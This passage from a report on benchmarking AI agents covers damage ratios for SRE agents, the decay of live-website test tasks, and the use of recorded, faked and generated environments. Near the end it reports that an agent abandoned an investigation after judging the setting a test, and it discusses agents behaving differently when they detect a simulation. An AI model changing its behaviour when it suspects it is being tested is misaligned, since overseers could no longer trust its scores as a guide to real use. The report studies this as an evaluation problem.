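D = ∫ min{1, e(t) + ℓ(t)} q(t) dt

where e(t) is the fraction of requests that fail at time t, ℓ(t) is the fraction that take longer than 2.5 seconds, and q(t) is the number of requests arriving each second. A request can be both slow and unsuccessful, so the two fractions can add up to more than one, and the minimum caps the sum. Multiplying by the request rate and adding up over the run gives an estimate of the number of degraded requests. The damage ratio is

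D(agent) / D(no action)

In Tian and colleagues' example, ten requests arrive each second. The share of degraded requests rises steadily from 0 to 20% in the first minute and falls back to 0 in the next. An average of one request a second is degraded over the 120 seconds, so D is 120. If the no-action run has a D of 240, the ratio is 50%, and the agent halved the damage. If the agent's D is 300 instead, the ratio is 125%, and users would have been better off without the agent. A pass rate can't show this harm, because an agent that fixes nothing and an agent that makes things worse both score zero.

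### Correcting a success rate

A no-action run can also correct an ordinary success rate. Suppose a benchmark has 100 faults. In no-action runs, 30 of them clear, and in the agent's runs, 50 end with a healthy system. The agent's apparent success rate is 50%, but 30 of those faults would have cleared anyway. It fixed 20 of the 70 that needed it:

(0.50 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.29, or 29%.

This calculation assumes that the same faults would have cleared without the agent. That assumption can be wrong simply because the runs differ in length. If the agent's runs last longer, and 40 faults would have cleared in that time, the agent fixed only 10 of 60, or 17%. The no-action runs should therefore last as long as the agent's.

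The formula also assumes that the agent broke none of the systems that would have recovered by themselves. If it broke ten of them, then 20 of the 50 healthy systems recovered without the agent and the agent repaired the other 30, which is 43% of the 70 that needed repair. The formula still gives 29%, which understates the agent's repairs and doesn't show that it broke ten systems.

The same formula works with a simple script instead of the no-action run as the baseline. If a restart loop could have passed the eight ITBench problems and no others, the baseline is 8/18. Stratus's corrected score is then (9/18 − 8/18) / (1 − 8/18), or 10%, which matches its one success on the ten remaining problems.

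### Why one no-action run is not enough

A no-action run takes place in a live system, so its results can vary for the same reasons an agent's can, even when the fault schedule is identical. A fault that clears in one no-action run may persist in the next.

With few faults, this uncertainty can exceed the correction itself. Suppose 6 of 20 faults clear in a single no-action run. If the faults clear independently, a rough 95% interval for the true rate of recovery without the agent runs from 10% to 50%. For an agent whose runs end healthy 50% of the time, the corrected score could be anywhere from 44% down to zero. Ten no-action runs with the same average would narrow the range of corrected scores to about 22% to 34%. Even this range is too narrow, because one overloaded machine can delay several recoveries in the same run, and because the calculation ignores the uncertainty in the agent's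 own 50%.

Tian and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one no-action recording per release is a limitation of their benchmark. Results from one of their agents, ORBIT, give a rough idea of how much this matters. ORBIT only read data and filed reports and never changed the system, so its runs were close to extra no-action runs and its damage ratio should have been about 100%. Averaged over three applications, the ratio was 92.8% with the model Kimi K2.5 and 98.6% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Another agent, OpsMem, took only five actions in three runs with Kimi K2.5 and had a ratio of 124.3%. Five bad actions could do that much harm, but the environment may have contributed.

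Differences in run length may explain part of the variation. SRE-Marathon adds and removes faults between the agent's turns, and some of those changes take minutes to deploy, so runs with the same schedule can differ in length. D adds up damage over the whole run, so it can grow when a fault lasts longer. The agent with the highest overall score, Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5, had a damage ratio of 92.1%, almost the same as ORBIT's 92.8% for changing nothing.

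## How live websites and data change between test runs

Site owners change prices, pages and rules for visitors without telling the people who test agents on their sites, so some tasks in live-website tests stop working over time. Developers then repair these tasks in different ways, and two scores on the same test may no longer come from the same tasks. Nobody can rerun last month's version of a shop's website without an agent to see how it behaves, as a tester can with a cluster they own.

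### Five kinds of change

The correct answer can change while the task stays the same. *WebLists* (Bohra, Saroyan and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to extract lists from the websites of 50 companies, such as every job a company is advertising. These lists change as companies fill jobs and advertise new ones. If a tester stores the list in March, an agent that reads the page correctly in April loses points for leaving out jobs that are no longer there. An agent that doesn't look at the page may score higher if its model learned the old list in training and repeats it.

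A task can also become impossible. One task in WebVoyager, a widely used test with 643 tasks on 15 live websites, is to find a vegetarian lasagna recipe that uses zucchini and has at least four stars. If the only such recipe fell to 3.9 stars, every agent would fail. The task can also get easier, because agents have less searching to do when more of these recipes reach four stars.

OSWorld tests agents on 361 desktop tasks. About 8% are impossible by design, and the agent should recognise this. But if a website change makes one of the other tasks impossible, an agent that correctly reports the problem still fails, because the scorer checks for a finished task.

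The layout of a page can change without affecting the information on it. One OSWorld task asks for the cheapest hotel in New York for two adults next weekend. In its 2025 review of the test, Epoch AI found that the scorer looks for elements at exact positions in the code of TripAdvisor's page. If TripAdvisor rearranges the page, an agent can find the right hotel and still fail. Agents that call an online service directly face a similar problem when the service renames a field in its replies. A redesign can also make a task easier, for example by adding a filter that saves the agent from reading several pages of results.

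Scoring methods that check a page's address instead of its layout keep working through more redesigns. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong et al., 2024) scores agents on the steps that every successful attempt must include, and identifies those steps from the address where possible. In a task about finding parking with free wi-fi on Yelp, the address must contain "WiFi.free". This check works whether the agent clicks a filter or arrives through a search engine, but it fails if Yelp renames the filter.

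The same agent can also get into a website on one run and be blocked on the next. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary now intermittently refuse access or show CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors. *BrowserArena*, which compares agents on the open web, lists CAPTCHAs and pop-up banners among its three most consistent sources of failure.

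Akkil and colleagues argue that expecting agents to get past CAPTCHAs by themselves is unrealistic and ethically doubtful. Under their rules, a person may solve the CAPTCHA for the agent. The tester may also repeat a run after an outage or a rate limit, but not after a mistake by the agent.

A website can show different content depending on the visitor's location. ESPN, for instance, may leave ice hockey off its home page in some countries. Pan and colleagues ran one GPT-3.5-based agent from three countries on 104 live tasks. It completed 16.5% of them from the United States, 21.2% from Singapore and 8.65% from the United Kingdom. The standard deviation over three American runs was two percentage points, so chance probably doesn't explain the low British score. The gap between the United States and Singapore is less certain, because switching from Chrome to Firefox in the United States raised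 the score by almost four points.

Finally, a test's own data can expire even if the website doesn't change. More than 75 WebVoyager tasks, about 12%, contain fixed dates. In one, the agent has to find a hotel in Bali for 1 to 4 January 2024, which no booking site can now offer. Testers usually move such dates forward, but the new date affects the difficulty. On many sites, an agent has to click through a calendar month by month, so booking a stay next week takes fewer clicks than booking one in eight months.

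### How fast live tasks decay

Most measurements of decay come from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of 2,350 tasks on 137 websites. It stores copies of web pages and the actions a person took to complete each task. About a year after its release, Pan and colleagues tried 780 of the tasks on the live websites. They had already left out tasks that mentioned specific dates or times, but 96 of the 780 (12%) had still expired. They dropped another 142 because the tasks were ambiguous or hard to score, which left 542.

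Over the next three months, 7 of the 542 expired, and the recorded actions for another 11 no longer matched the website. If tasks kept expiring at that rate, the share lost in a year would be

1 − (1 − 7/542)⁴ ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

Seven is a small number, so the rough 95% interval for the yearly loss is wide, from 2% to 10%. A rate below 12% would make sense, because the first check had already removed the tasks most likely to break.

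Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, rechecked 650 randomly chosen Mind2Web tasks about two years after the benchmark's release and found that 47% were either invalid or had outdated reference actions. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *WebForge*, cite this as nearly half of the tasks becoming outdated within two years. The share of tasks that became impossible could be well below 47%, because Xue and colleagues don't give separate figures for the two problems, and a task can remain possible after a redesign makes its recorded clicks useless. This happened to 11 of the 18 tasks that changed during Pan and colleagues' three-month period.

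The 12% and the 47% don't show a trend over time either, because Pan and colleagues left out tasks with dates and counted only expired tasks, while Xue and colleagues sampled the whole collection and counted outdated actions too. Both figures describe tasks that people wrote for the websites of 2023, and tasks for other websites could go out of date faster or slower.

Epoch AI judged that about 10% of OSWorld's desktop tasks rely on live data from the internet, so they could decay. Some of these are as fragile as the hotel search, while others only need a particular web address to keep working. There is no estimate of how many have already decayed.

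Even the lower figure matters for scores. Suppose an agent solves 60% of the tasks in a new test, and 12% of the tasks then become impossible. If those tasks were of average difficulty, the agent's score falls to 0.60 × 0.88, or about 53%. That seven-point loss is larger than any spread Bjarnason and colleagues found between repeated runs of an unchanged agent.

Pan and colleagues found some evidence that website changes may affect agents unequally and so alter their ranking. They used 40 tasks to compare GPT-4 with MindAct, a model trained on Mind2Web's stored pages. On the stored pages, MindAct chose the right action in 44.3% of steps and GPT-4 in 28.4%. On the live websites a year later, MindAct completed 25.5% of the required steps and GPT-4 completed 41.1%.

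A model trained on old pages might well suffer more from a redesign. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the reversal came from changes to the websites, because the scoring also differed between the two tests. On the stored pages, an agent got credit only for repeating the recorded action, which penalises a general model that finds another valid route.

### WebVoyager's diverging versions

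The original developers of WebVoyager have not kept its tasks up to date, so the teams that use it have made their own repairs. Akkil and colleagues compared how those teams tested their agents. These are five of the results they list:

| Agent | Tasks scored | Known changes to the tasks | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 643 | Moved dates forward by eight months | 73.2% |
| Convergence | 640 | Removed 3 | 82% |
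| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | Removed 8 and rewrote many others | 85.8% |
| OpenAI's Operator | Unknown | Removed an unknown number | 87% |
| Browser Use | 588 | Removed 55 | 89% |

Browser Use's developers called the 55 tasks impossible. Akkil and colleagues say many were only difficult, though they don't say how many. They also object to how Skyvern rewrote tasks. One original task asked for a chocolate chip cookie recipe with five stars, and Skyvern's version accepts 4.5. Five-star recipes are rare, so the original task can require an agent to search several pages of results.

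Three of the comparison's five authors also helped build Agent-E, one of the competing agents in the table, which is a reason for some caution about their view of which tasks were merely difficult. But the differences in the number of tasks don't depend on that view, and they are large enough to affect the ranking.

Browser Use passed about 523 of its 588 tasks. If it had attempted the other 55, its score on all 643 would have been between 81% (523/643) and 90% (578/643). The same calculation gives Skyvern about 85% to 86%. Browser Use's reported three-point lead could therefore have been a deficit of up to five points. The calculation also treats Skyvern's rewritten tasks as if they were the originals.

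Removing impossible tasks is reasonable, because keeping them would have lowered every agent's score. But each team decided for itself which tasks to remove, after it had a reason to want a high score. Even an honest team could easily mistake a task its agent never solves for one that no agent can solve.

The teams also differed in how they scored the runs. Browser Use scored its runs automatically, then had people review the tasks marked as failed or unknown. The reviewers could catch successes the scorer had missed, but not runs it had wrongly marked as successful. The Agent-E team had people judge every run and counted CAPTCHAs as failures. That team ran its agent from India, while most of the other teams didn't report a location.

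Akkil and colleagues built their own version of WebVoyager with 535 tasks. Operator succeeded in 68.6% of them, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on the original. The new version is also harder, so the gap doesn't measure how much the websites had changed or how generous OpenAI's scoring was. Akkil and colleagues replaced easy tasks with more demanding ones and required agents to use a named website, whereas in the original an agent that gets stuck on one site can look for the answer elsewhere.

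### Questions whose answers stay the same

Some test builders have stopped using live websites. OSWorld 2.0 hosts its own versions of 31 websites, according to Snorkel AI, and WebForge uses generated ones. Others keep the live websites but ask only for facts that won't change. For example, Akkil and colleagues added a task that asks what earnings per share Adobe forecast for the first quarter of 2024 in its results for the previous quarter. Adobe may redesign its website, but the forecast in that press release will stay the same.

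A task can become harder or easier even if its answer stays the same. It gets harder if the page moves or the website starts blocking agents, and easier if the answer ends up in a model's training data, because an agent then no longer has to visit the website. Akkil and colleagues estimate that about 15% of the original WebVoyager tasks were too easy because a model could answer them from memory or with a simple search. Xue and colleagues built a basic agent that ran a Google search and opened a result, and it solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. The answer to the Adobe question is harder to find by accident, but a model that has learned the press release can also answer it from memory.

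Fixed questions also leave out much of what people want agents to do. Xue and colleagues point out that such questions exclude tasks that consist of doing something on a website, as well as requests for current information. A hotel's price next weekend is an example of such information.

*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a test of agents that search the web and cite their sources, identified 57 tasks that clearly depend on current information, such as product prices. Most of the systems it tested did worse on these tasks than on the rest, but Operator, which works through a browser, did about as well on both. A test made up only of questions whose answers don't change could therefore overrate systems that rely on a search engine's older copy of a page.

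### Checking an answer against the page it cites

*Mind2Web 2* doesn't need a stored answer, because its scorer checks whether the agent's answer meets the conditions of the task. In one task, the agent has to choose five pieces of furniture from IKEA within a budget. The scorer works as follows:

1. A language model extracts each item, price and web address from the agent's answer.
2. The scorer opens the cited pages and takes screenshots.
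3. A language model checks each statement against the screenshot of its page.
4. A program combines the results. Breaking an essential condition, such as the budget, reduces the score to zero. Otherwise, the agent gets partial credit for each correct item.

An answer that stays within the budget and gets four of the five items right would score 0.8. If IKEA replaces its whole range next year, the conditions still apply, and an agent can meet them with different furniture.

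To test the scorers, a reviewer who had not helped develop them repeated 720 of their checks, on 30 answers to 15 tasks. The reviewer's results differed from the scorers' on 35 checks. After going over these cases together, the reviewer and a developer of the scorers attributed 27 to human error and seven to the scorers, which makes the scorers 99% accurate per check. But each answer needs many checks, and a mistake in an essential one can change the whole result, so the seven errors could have affected up to seven of the 30 answers.

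Four of the seven errors occurred because the evidence was in sections of the page that open only when clicked, so the screenshot didn't show it. In the remaining disagreement, the agent answered 2016 and cited two pages, one listing 2016 and the other 2017. The scorer accepted the answer because it requires only one supporting page. That rule is convenient when sources conflict, but it also lets an agent get credit for citing an outdated page.

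Timing can also cause errors. If a shop raises a price after the agent reads it but before the scorer opens the page, the scorer can mark a true statement as false. The scorer also can't keep the task equally hard from one run to the next. If IKEA's prices rose until no five suitable pieces fit the budget, the scorer would be right to reject every agent's answer. During a sale, the same task would be easier.

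### Computing the answer at test time

For tasks such as listing job adverts, a tester can replace the stored answer with a program that finds the current one. Bohra and colleagues wrote a reference script for each of their 200 combinations of website and task. They run the script just before testing an agent to collect a reference list, then measure the agent's precision (the share of its entries that appear in the reference list) and recall (the share of the reference list that it found).

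The delay between the two runs can still lower an agent's score. Suppose a company advertises 100 jobs when the script runs, then removes four and adds four before the agent reads the page. An agent that copies the page perfectly shares 96 entries with the script's reference list, so its precision and recall are both 96%. A slow agent would tend to lose more points this way than a fast one. Running the script again after the agent finishes and ignoring jobs that appear in only one of the two reference lists would remove most of this error.

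Bohra and colleagues claim that their measurements don't deteriorate over time. That is true of the job lists but probably not of the scripts, which start from a stored web address and depend on how each page is built. If a redesign makes a script miss half of the jobs, a perfect agent gets a precision of 50%. A script that returns nothing is less dangerous because the tester will notice. Someone therefore has to maintain 200 scripts for as long as the test is in use.

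The script also has to receive the same pages as the agent. The pages may differ if the script runs in another country or gets past a block that stops the agent. Even when the page is the same, its link can differ between visits, because websites often add a random tracking code. Bohra and colleagues ignore that code when they compare links.

The method suits tasks that a conventional program can do, such as listing jobs or reading a price. A script that finds "a highly rated hotel" is harder to write because the programmer must first decide what counts as highly rated. Akkil and colleagues found several WebVoyager tasks with wording this vague. A script for these tasks would give a stable answer only if it replaced the vague instruction with a precise rule that the agent never saw.

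### Dated versions and rescored results

When a task has to change, testers can at least record the change. Akkil and colleagues replace fixed dates with instructions such as "20 days from now", and a program fills in the actual dates when the test begins. This keeps the dates in hotel-booking tasks in the future, and about equally far ahead in each run. The tasks can still differ slightly. A test on 20 October, for example, needs a date in November, which may take an extra click in the calendar compared with a test on 5 October. Two teams that want to compare agents should therefore use the same filled-in tasks at about the same time.

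OSWorld shows the problem with unclear version labels. Its developers revised most of the task instructions in July 2025 and released the result as OSWorld-Verified. By the time of Epoch AI's review, they had changed about another 10%, and people still called every version OSWorld. Correcting faulty tasks improves a test, but the higher scores can look like progress by the agents. If 10% of the tasks are broken and an agent solves 60% of the others, it scores 54%. After the repairs, the same agent should score about 60%.

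Akkil and colleagues propose that test maintainers formally remove tasks that have become impossible and recalculate every earlier result without them. Suppose agent A passed 60 of 100 tasks in 2024, but by 2026, 20 of the tasks are impossible, including 15 that A had passed. A's recalculated score is 45 out of 80, which can be compared with the score of agent B, which passes 50 of the same 80 tasks in 2026.

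| Treatment of the 20 impossible tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them for both agents | 60% | 50% |
| Remove them for B only | 60% | 62.5% |
| Remove them for both agents | 56% | 62.5% |

Keeping the tasks that B could not attempt makes B look worse than A, although B did better on the 80 tasks that both agents could attempt. Removing the tasks B could not attempt from B's score alone ranks the agents correctly here but understates B's lead.

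To rescore A, the maintainer needs to know which tasks it passed, not just its overall percentage. Several WebVoyager teams didn't publish which tasks they had removed. Akkil and colleagues recommend publishing a video or a full set of screenshots for every run, which would also let others check whether a task was impossible or the agent had failed.

Rescoring doesn't help with tasks that are still possible but have become easier or harder, because A was tested on the 2024 version of those websites and B on the 2026 version. The only direct remedy is to run A again, which is impossible if its developer has withdrawn the model. The test also shrinks as tasks expire. If 12% expired every year, 643 tasks would fall to about 438 after three years, and the remaining tasks would tend to come from websites that rarely change.

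Xue and colleagues plan to keep their test, Online-Mind2Web, at 300 tasks by replacing each expired task with one of similar difficulty. They classify difficulty by the number of steps a person needs: up to five is easy, six to ten is medium and eleven or more is hard. But they also note that the same request can be much harder on one website than on another because of the site's design. The old task has stopped working by the time anyone replaces it, so nobody can run the same agent on both to check whether they are equally hard.

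## Replacing the live environment with snapshots and simulations

Testers who can't keep a live environment from changing can replace it with stored replies, simulated services or a website built for the test. The environment then stays the same between runs unless the testers change it. But a substitute contains less than the system it replaces, and the missing parts can make the test easier than the real work.

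### Recording a broken cluster

Wang and colleagues still break a real cluster, but they save what they find, so they need to break it only once per incident. The current version of their benchmark, Cloud-OpsBench, contains 754 recorded incidents covering 57 types of fault. The incidents come from TrainTicket and from OnlineBoutique, a sample shop with 11 services. Software makes each recording in four steps:

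1. It restores the application to a clean state and checks that it works.
2. It injects the fault.
3. It checks that the defect is active and that the expected symptoms have appeared.
4. It runs 12 diagnostic tools on the broken cluster, covering the objects, machines and source files that belong to the case, and saves the replies.

During a test, the agent calls the same tools, but the replies come from a file of saved replies. An OnlineBoutique incident has 599 saved replies on average, and a TrainTicket incident has 1,708.

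In one OnlineBoutique case, the fault is in a Kubernetes object called a Service, which passes requests to pods whose labels match a list of requirements, its selector. The selector requires the labels "app=currencyservice" and "env=production". The pods lack the second label, so the Service has nowhere to send requests. An agent that suspects this might ask for the pods' labels:

1. The agent calls the tool GetResources, asks for pods and adds the option that shows labels.
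2. The replay software checks that the request is valid and puts it into a standard form, so that two ways of writing the same request lead to the same stored reply.
3. It returns the reply that the real cluster gave during the recording.
4. The agent sees that "env=production" is missing and decides what to ask next.

A second agent that asks for the labels a year later gets the same reply. If an agent reads the application's configuration file instead, it finds the same mismatch, because the recording includes both the labels and the file.

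Self-repair can still interfere while the software is recording. A fault that lasts eight seconds, like the deleted pod on Coker's laptop, would probably disappear before the software had saved 599 replies. A container that keeps crashing might appear as running in one reply and waiting to restart in another, though every agent would at least see the same inconsistency.

Replay also saves a lot of work. Testing eleven models on 754 incidents takes 8,294 investigations, and on a live cluster each would need a clean application, a new fault and a cleanup afterwards.

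### Comparing agents on the same incidents

GLM-5.1 did best on OnlineBoutique, where it identified both the faulty component and the type of fault in 78% of cases. GPT-5 did best on TrainTicket, with 68%. All eleven models averaged 59% on OnlineBoutique and 49% on TrainTicket.

Wang and colleagues also kept GLM-5.1 as the model and changed the software that organised its investigation. On TrainTicket, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls scored 55%, while the coding agent Codex scored 67%. Both investigated the same recorded incidents, so a milder fault in one run can't explain the gap.

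The model's own randomness could still explain part of the difference in scores. If it shifts scores by up to six points, as in Bjarnason and colleagues' coding tests, the 12-point gap on TrainTicket is probably real, but the five-point gap on OnlineBoutique (81% versus 86%) could be chance.

Fixed incidents also let testers check whether an agent gathered the evidence for its answer. For the currencyservice fault, the required evidence is

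M₁ ∧ [M₄ ∨ (M₂ ∧ M₃)]

where M₁ is the fact that the Service has no pods behind it, M₂ is the selector's requirements, M₃ is the pods' labels, and M₄ is the configuration file that shows both. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". An agent that finds M₁ and M₂ but never looks at the labels has half of what the brackets require, so it scores (1 + ½)/2 = 0.75.

GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis without all the required evidence in 33% of OnlineBoutique cases. In a similar case, an agent correctly reported that the selector for shippingservice didn't match its pods, though it had never looked at the pods' labels. The recording shows that the selector had an underscore that the label lacked.

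### Queries nobody recorded

If an agent requests data that wasn't recorded, the replay software returns an error or an empty result. An empty result can mislead the agent, because an empty list of pods on a real cluster means that there are no pods, but in a replay it can also mean that the pods weren't recorded. For example, if the recording covers only the application's own pods and the agent tries to check the cluster's DNS pods, it could get an empty list and wrongly blame DNS for the failure.

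Wang and colleagues keep a case only if the recording contains all the evidence it requires, so at least one route to the answer always works. They don't report how often agents asked for something outside the recordings, which makes it hard to know how many wrong diagnoses came from gaps in the replay.

The gaps are much larger if the tester records only what one agent asked. SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE* describes this method at iLert, a German company whose agent investigates production failures. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping software services available.) Yildiz, who runs the company, said it tests the agent by deliberately causing problems in its staging environment, the internal system where it tries out changes. Several copies of that environment would cost too much, so iLert also records real investigations, including every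 tool call and reply, and replays them when it changes the agent's model or instructions.

On OnlineBoutique, GPT-5 made fewer than five queries per case on average. A recording of one such investigation would hold less than 1% of the 599 replies that Wang and colleagues saved. A new model that made different queries would soon need replies that weren't recorded. Yildiz didn't explain what the replay returns then. If it returns errors, the test favours models that investigate in the same way as the recorded one.

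iLert's scoring could have a similar effect. The company compares the new report with the original, either by asking a language model to judge them or by measuring how similar the two texts are. People label the original investigations as good or bad, which should help, but a better explanation could still lose points for being different.

### Why a recording can't test a repair

The recorded replies for the currencyservice fault all describe the cluster in one state. Suppose an agent could repair the fault by removing "env=production" from the selector, and then checked its work. The replay would still return the old selector and show no pods behind the Service, so a correct repair would look like a failure. Cloud-OpsBench avoids this problem by limiting agents to read-only tools.

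To test repairs, the tester would need a recording of every state the agent could create. If an agent could change just ten settings, each with two possible values, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. At 599 replies per state, one incident would need

1,024 × 599 = 613,376 replies.

Even that would not be enough for metastable failures, which depend on the system's history as well as its settings.

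Another option is to have the agent describe a repair and have a scorer compare it with a stored one. But the currencyservice fault has at least two good repairs, editing the selector or adding the missing label to the pods, and a scorer that stored only one could reject the other. The comparison also wouldn't show whether the proposed commands would break something else.

Some diagnosis requires action too. An engineer might restart a program to see whether an error returns, or wait ten minutes to see whether a queue grows. A recording returns the same data each time an agent queries it, although timestamped logs and alerts preserve some of the incident's history. SREGym keeps its clusters live, so its agents can make a change and observe what happens.

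### How much unrelated material a snapshot needs

A fault is easier to investigate if the snapshot contains little else. Datadog, a monitoring software company, found this while testing Bits Investigation, its agent for diagnosing production failures. Barton gives the company's own account in *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*.

Datadog first tried rerunning investigations on live systems. But the environments changed between runs, and the telemetry (the metrics, logs and traces that systems emit) eventually expired, so older investigations could not be repeated. The company now turns each incident into a test case that contains the true cause, which the agent never sees, and a "world snapshot" of the signals available at the time.

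Unlike the saved replies in Cloud-OpsBench, Datadog's snapshots preserve the queries that lead to the relevant metrics, logs and events, along with the relationships between them, but not the raw data. Datadog then builds a simulated environment from the snapshot and runs the agent inside it. Each case's data are isolated, so one investigation can't contaminate another. Barton doesn't explain how the simulated environment answers a query once the original data have expired.

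The early snapshots held only the signals directly tied to the cause. Barton compares these tests to "an open-book exam with only the relevant pages." The agent did worse in production, where it also had to search through unrelated services and background errors.

Datadog therefore widened the snapshots to include components that shared a platform, team or monitor with those involved in the failure, and some that only had similar names. It couldn't recover material that had already expired, so it discarded many of the old cases. The pass rate fell by roughly 11%, and the number of cases by 35%.

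The 11% is not a clean measure of how much the narrow snapshots had flattered the agent, because the set of cases changed at the same time. Suppose the agent had passed 800 of 1,000 cases, and Datadog then lost 350 cases of which the agent had passed 90%, or 315. Its pass rate on the remaining 650 would be

(800 − 315) / 650 ≈ 75%,

a drop of five points without any added noise. It is also unclear whether Barton means 11% of the old pass rate or 11 percentage points. He writes that the wider snapshots made the tests predictive of the agent's behaviour in production, but he gives no figures for this. His explanation is plausible, since it is easier to find the broken service among three than among thirty.

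Bits also helps write its own tests. When a customer comments on an investigation, Bits uses the comment and its own findings to draft a description of the true cause and choose the queries for the snapshot. People review drafts with low confidence scores. This produces test cases much faster than writing them by hand, but the snapshots may suit the current agent better than a later version that looks for different data. Capturing a wider range of data presumably reduces this risk.

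### Imitated services

At Cleric, creating one test on real infrastructure sometimes took a week. After the team gave up on real clusters, it used a language model to imitate the services its agent called, as Pienaar explained in the MLOps Community conversation. For example, when the agent requested logs, the model could generate fake ones.

An environment simulated by a language model has no Kubernetes controllers to undo a fault, and it can answer any query. But Pienaar said it brought randomness back. The model might generate a memory error in one run and a network timeout in the next. Its replies could also be inconsistent within a run, such as listing a pod and later reporting that it doesn't exist. If the agent then failed, either the agent's model or the simulator could be the cause. Saving the generated replies would make them repeatable, but like other recordings, they would not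 cover queries that hadn't been saved.

Cleric then built fakes, which are simplified working versions of services that use ordinary code to compute replies from stored data. The same query gives the same reply every time, and the agent can still make requests that nobody anticipated, such as a log search over an unusual period. The fakes cover only part of what the real services can do. Pienaar said that covering everything in a product like Datadog's would amount to building Datadog.

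Pienaar expects skills to carry over between similar products, so that an agent that searches logs well in one will probably do well in another. If he is right, a tester doesn't need a separate fake for each product. But a fake can't reveal mistakes that depend on the peculiarities of a real service, and he acknowledged that there may be some.

### When an agent notices the simulation

Pienaar wanted the fakes to fool the agent, but they didn't fool some newer models. One agent abandoned an investigation because the setting looked to it like a simulation or a test. The evidence for this is thin, since Pienaar was describing a screenshot his co-founder had posted and couldn't remember the agent's exact words.

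Cleric responded by making the pod names and log contents more realistic. It also began telling the agent in its instructions that it was in a simulation and should work as if the system were real. Pienaar didn't know whether this would backfire.

An agent that gives up is easy to notice. One that kept going but was more or less careful than it would be on a real system would be harder to spot, and its score would be a poor guide to its behaviour in production. Telling the agent it is in a simulation doesn't solve this, because an agent in production doesn't get that message.

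Recordings of real clusters may be more convincing than fakes, but they can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. OnlineBoutique and TrainTicket are widely used test applications, so a model could recognise their service names from its training data.

### Websites built for the test

Fake websites can also replace live ones. In WebForge, Yuan and colleagues use four AI agents to build them. The first plans a task and its solution, and the second builds a website for the task using images, product details and news text from real sites. The third adds pop-up adverts, cookie notices and network delays. The fourth follows the planned solution in a real browser to check that it works within 50 actions.

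Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed this check. Gemini-3-Pro, the best model tested, completed 75.9% of them. The check may also have removed tasks that were possible but too hard for the checking agent.

Each website is a set of files that needs no outside service, so its prices and pages don't change. The agent can still act on it, because the browser stores the contents of a shopping basket or a completed form. In some tasks, the website computes a code from everything the agent has done, and the agent reports that code as its answer. Clearing the browser's storage should restore the starting state.

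Keeping the whole website on the test machine means an agent could search the files for the answer. The websites therefore encrypt their data and disguise their source code. They also produce misleading codes, so that an agent can't easily tell a wrong result from the right one.

Yuan and colleagues argue that test websites without pop-ups and delays make agents look more robust than they are. Datadog's experience was similar, but Yuan and colleagues didn't measure the effect. They counted how many tasks passed the final check with and without the third agent, but didn't test how pop-ups changed agents' scores.

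### A fixed collection in place of live search

A test of research agents has to account for changes in the search engine as well as in the pages. BrowseComp contains 1,266 questions about hard-to-find facts, and agents usually answer them using a commercial search service, whose provider can change the index or ranking without notice.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaced live search with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. The researchers gave a language model each question with its answer and had it find web pages that supported every clue. People then checked the pages and looked for more where the evidence was incomplete. To make the search difficult, the researchers split each question into simpler ones, ran those through Google and added the results to the collection as distractions.

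The researchers kept 830 questions and dropped the other 436, about a third, for reasons such as missing evidence or pages they couldn't download. The fixed test therefore favours questions whose evidence is easy to find and save. The remaining evidence seems sound, because GPT-4.1 answered 93% of the questions correctly when the researchers gave it the supporting documents.

Because the documents were fixed, the researchers could change the search program and keep everything else the same. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25, an older method that matches words, and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that compares meanings. On the live web, a tester who saw a 14-point change between two runs might think the agent had caused it, even if the search provider had changed its system.

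A fixed collection can also keep results comparable over time. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on the same 830 questions and 100,195 documents. It also uses a 1 November 2023 copy of English Wikipedia containing about six million articles. *CAFE* (2026), which describes a way to train search agents, uses the BrowseComp-Plus collection too.

The collection could still be too small to represent a search of the web. To check this, Chen and colleagues added documents from a general web collection, which brought the total to 9,771,311. They describe the result as roughly ten times larger, but it is nearly 100 times the original size. They then retested two weaker models. These are the results for Qwen3-32B:

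| Search program | Original collection | Enlarged collection |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 10.4% | 7.1% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the original collection is large enough, because enlarging it didn't change the ranking of the search programs. But the gap between the programs shrank from about seven points to less than two. They didn't repeat the check with GPT-5, so the small collection may overstate how well the strongest agents perform, as Datadog's early snapshots did with Bits.

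### Recordings, fakes and full replicas

A full replica, such as Cleric's original clusters or iLert's staging environment, is a separate running copy of a real system. The table compares full replicas with recordings and fakes.

| | Recording | Fake | Full replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same query always gets the same reply | High if the code contains no randomness | Low, because the system can repair itself and its data change |
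| Freedom of action | The agent can only read, and only what someone recorded | The agent can take any action that the builders included | The agent can do almost anything the real system allows |
| Upkeep | Testers make new recordings when the system or the tools change | Programmers add functions as agents need them | Testers pay for the machines and restore them after each run |
| Realism | Real replies, but frozen at one time | Depends on the builders, and agents may notice the difference | High, though the traffic and faults may be artificial |

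A fixed document collection falls between a recording and a fake. The agent can only read the documents, but it can submit any query, and the search program computes the results.

Recordings need less upkeep than replicas, but they go out of date. Cloud-OpsBench's recordings come from Kubernetes 1.31, and version 1.36 is already in use. Wang and colleagues expect this to cause few problems because engineers' diagnostic commands rarely change. When an update alters a fault or a tool, they can break the cluster again and replace the affected recordings. Scores from the old and new recordings would then need separate version labels, as scores do when someone repairs a web task.

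A team can also combine methods. iLert replays recordings to check a new model and runs complete investigations in its staging environment. An agent that will repair systems as well as diagnose them needs some tests in an environment that responds to its actions, because other tests can't show whether a repair works.

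## Keeping the environment live and scheduling its changes

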